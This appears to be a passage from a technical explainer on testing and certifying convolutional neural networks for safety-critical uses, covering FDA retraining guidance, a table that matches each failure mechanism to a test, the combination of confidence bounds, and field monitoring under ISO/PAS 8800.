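FDA guidance covers retraining. Final guidance from December 2024 allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes planned changes to the software and the tests each one must pass. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends evidence for the whole life of an AI-enabled device, including its performance in patient subgroups and plans for monitoring it after release. Both suit CNNs, since a new scanner can lower accuracy without a change in the software.

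### Matching each failure to a test

No standard provides a complete list of CNN tests, so developers have to build their own from the known failure mechanisms. The table gives a starting point. The pass mark for each measure depends on the hazard and on which errors the rest of the system can catch.

| Failure mechanism | Test | Pass measure | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | Shift each image through every alignment with the sampling grid | Worst-case accuracy | Fractional shifts and untested objects |
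| Padding | Zero image, then the same object at points across the frame | Lowest detection rate at any position | Other object sizes and backgrounds |
| Shortcuts and misleading backgrounds | Edit the suspected cue, swap backgrounds, score subgroups | Lowest group accuracy, and change in output compared with a control edit | Cues that nobody has suspected |
| Small adversarial changes | Several strong attacks, including one designed for the network's defence | Accuracy under attack at a range of budgets | Resistance to better attacks |
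| Small changes within a fixed budget | Formal verification | Certified accuracy | Other images, larger changes and errors in the verifier |
| Patches and altered objects | Complete approaches, with patches designed for the shipped network | Share of approaches with a correct detection in time to stop | Other patches, sizes and lighting |
| Image corruption | Calibrated simulations and real images | Accuracy in the worst condition, measured on fresh images | Untested combinations of damage |
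| Change of setting | New labelled images from each country, hospital or camera | Accuracy at each site | New sites and later changes |
| Errors the monitor misses | Run the monitor on the network's own mistakes | Share of errors without an alarm | Kinds of error absent from the tests |
| Hardware faults | Fault injection in the compressed network, checked against a beam test | Share of faults that cause an undetected wrong answer | Fault patterns that the simulation leaves out |
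| Failures common to several networks | Run all of them on the same images | Share of one network's failures that the others repeat | Rare joint failures |

Good results in one row cannot compensate for poor results in another. A network that resists every pixel attack may still miss objects near the edge of the frame. Uncertainty also adds up across the rows. If a safety case depends on ten statistical bounds, each with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. To have 95% confidence in all ten, the developer can set each at 99.5%. For a test with no failures, this raises the bound from 3/n to about 5.3/n, so reaching the same bound takes about three quarters more test images.

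Evidence from use can strengthen the case after release. ISO/PAS 8800 includes field data collection, periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, retraining and re-approval. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day covers 300,000 hours in a month, far more than a typical test programme. But on the road, the cars have no correct answers to check the network's output against. They can record hard braking and moments when the driver takes over, but if the network misses a pedestrian who steps back in time, the data may show no sign of the error. Manufacturers therefore need to label a random sample of ordinary recordings as well as investigate reported incidents.
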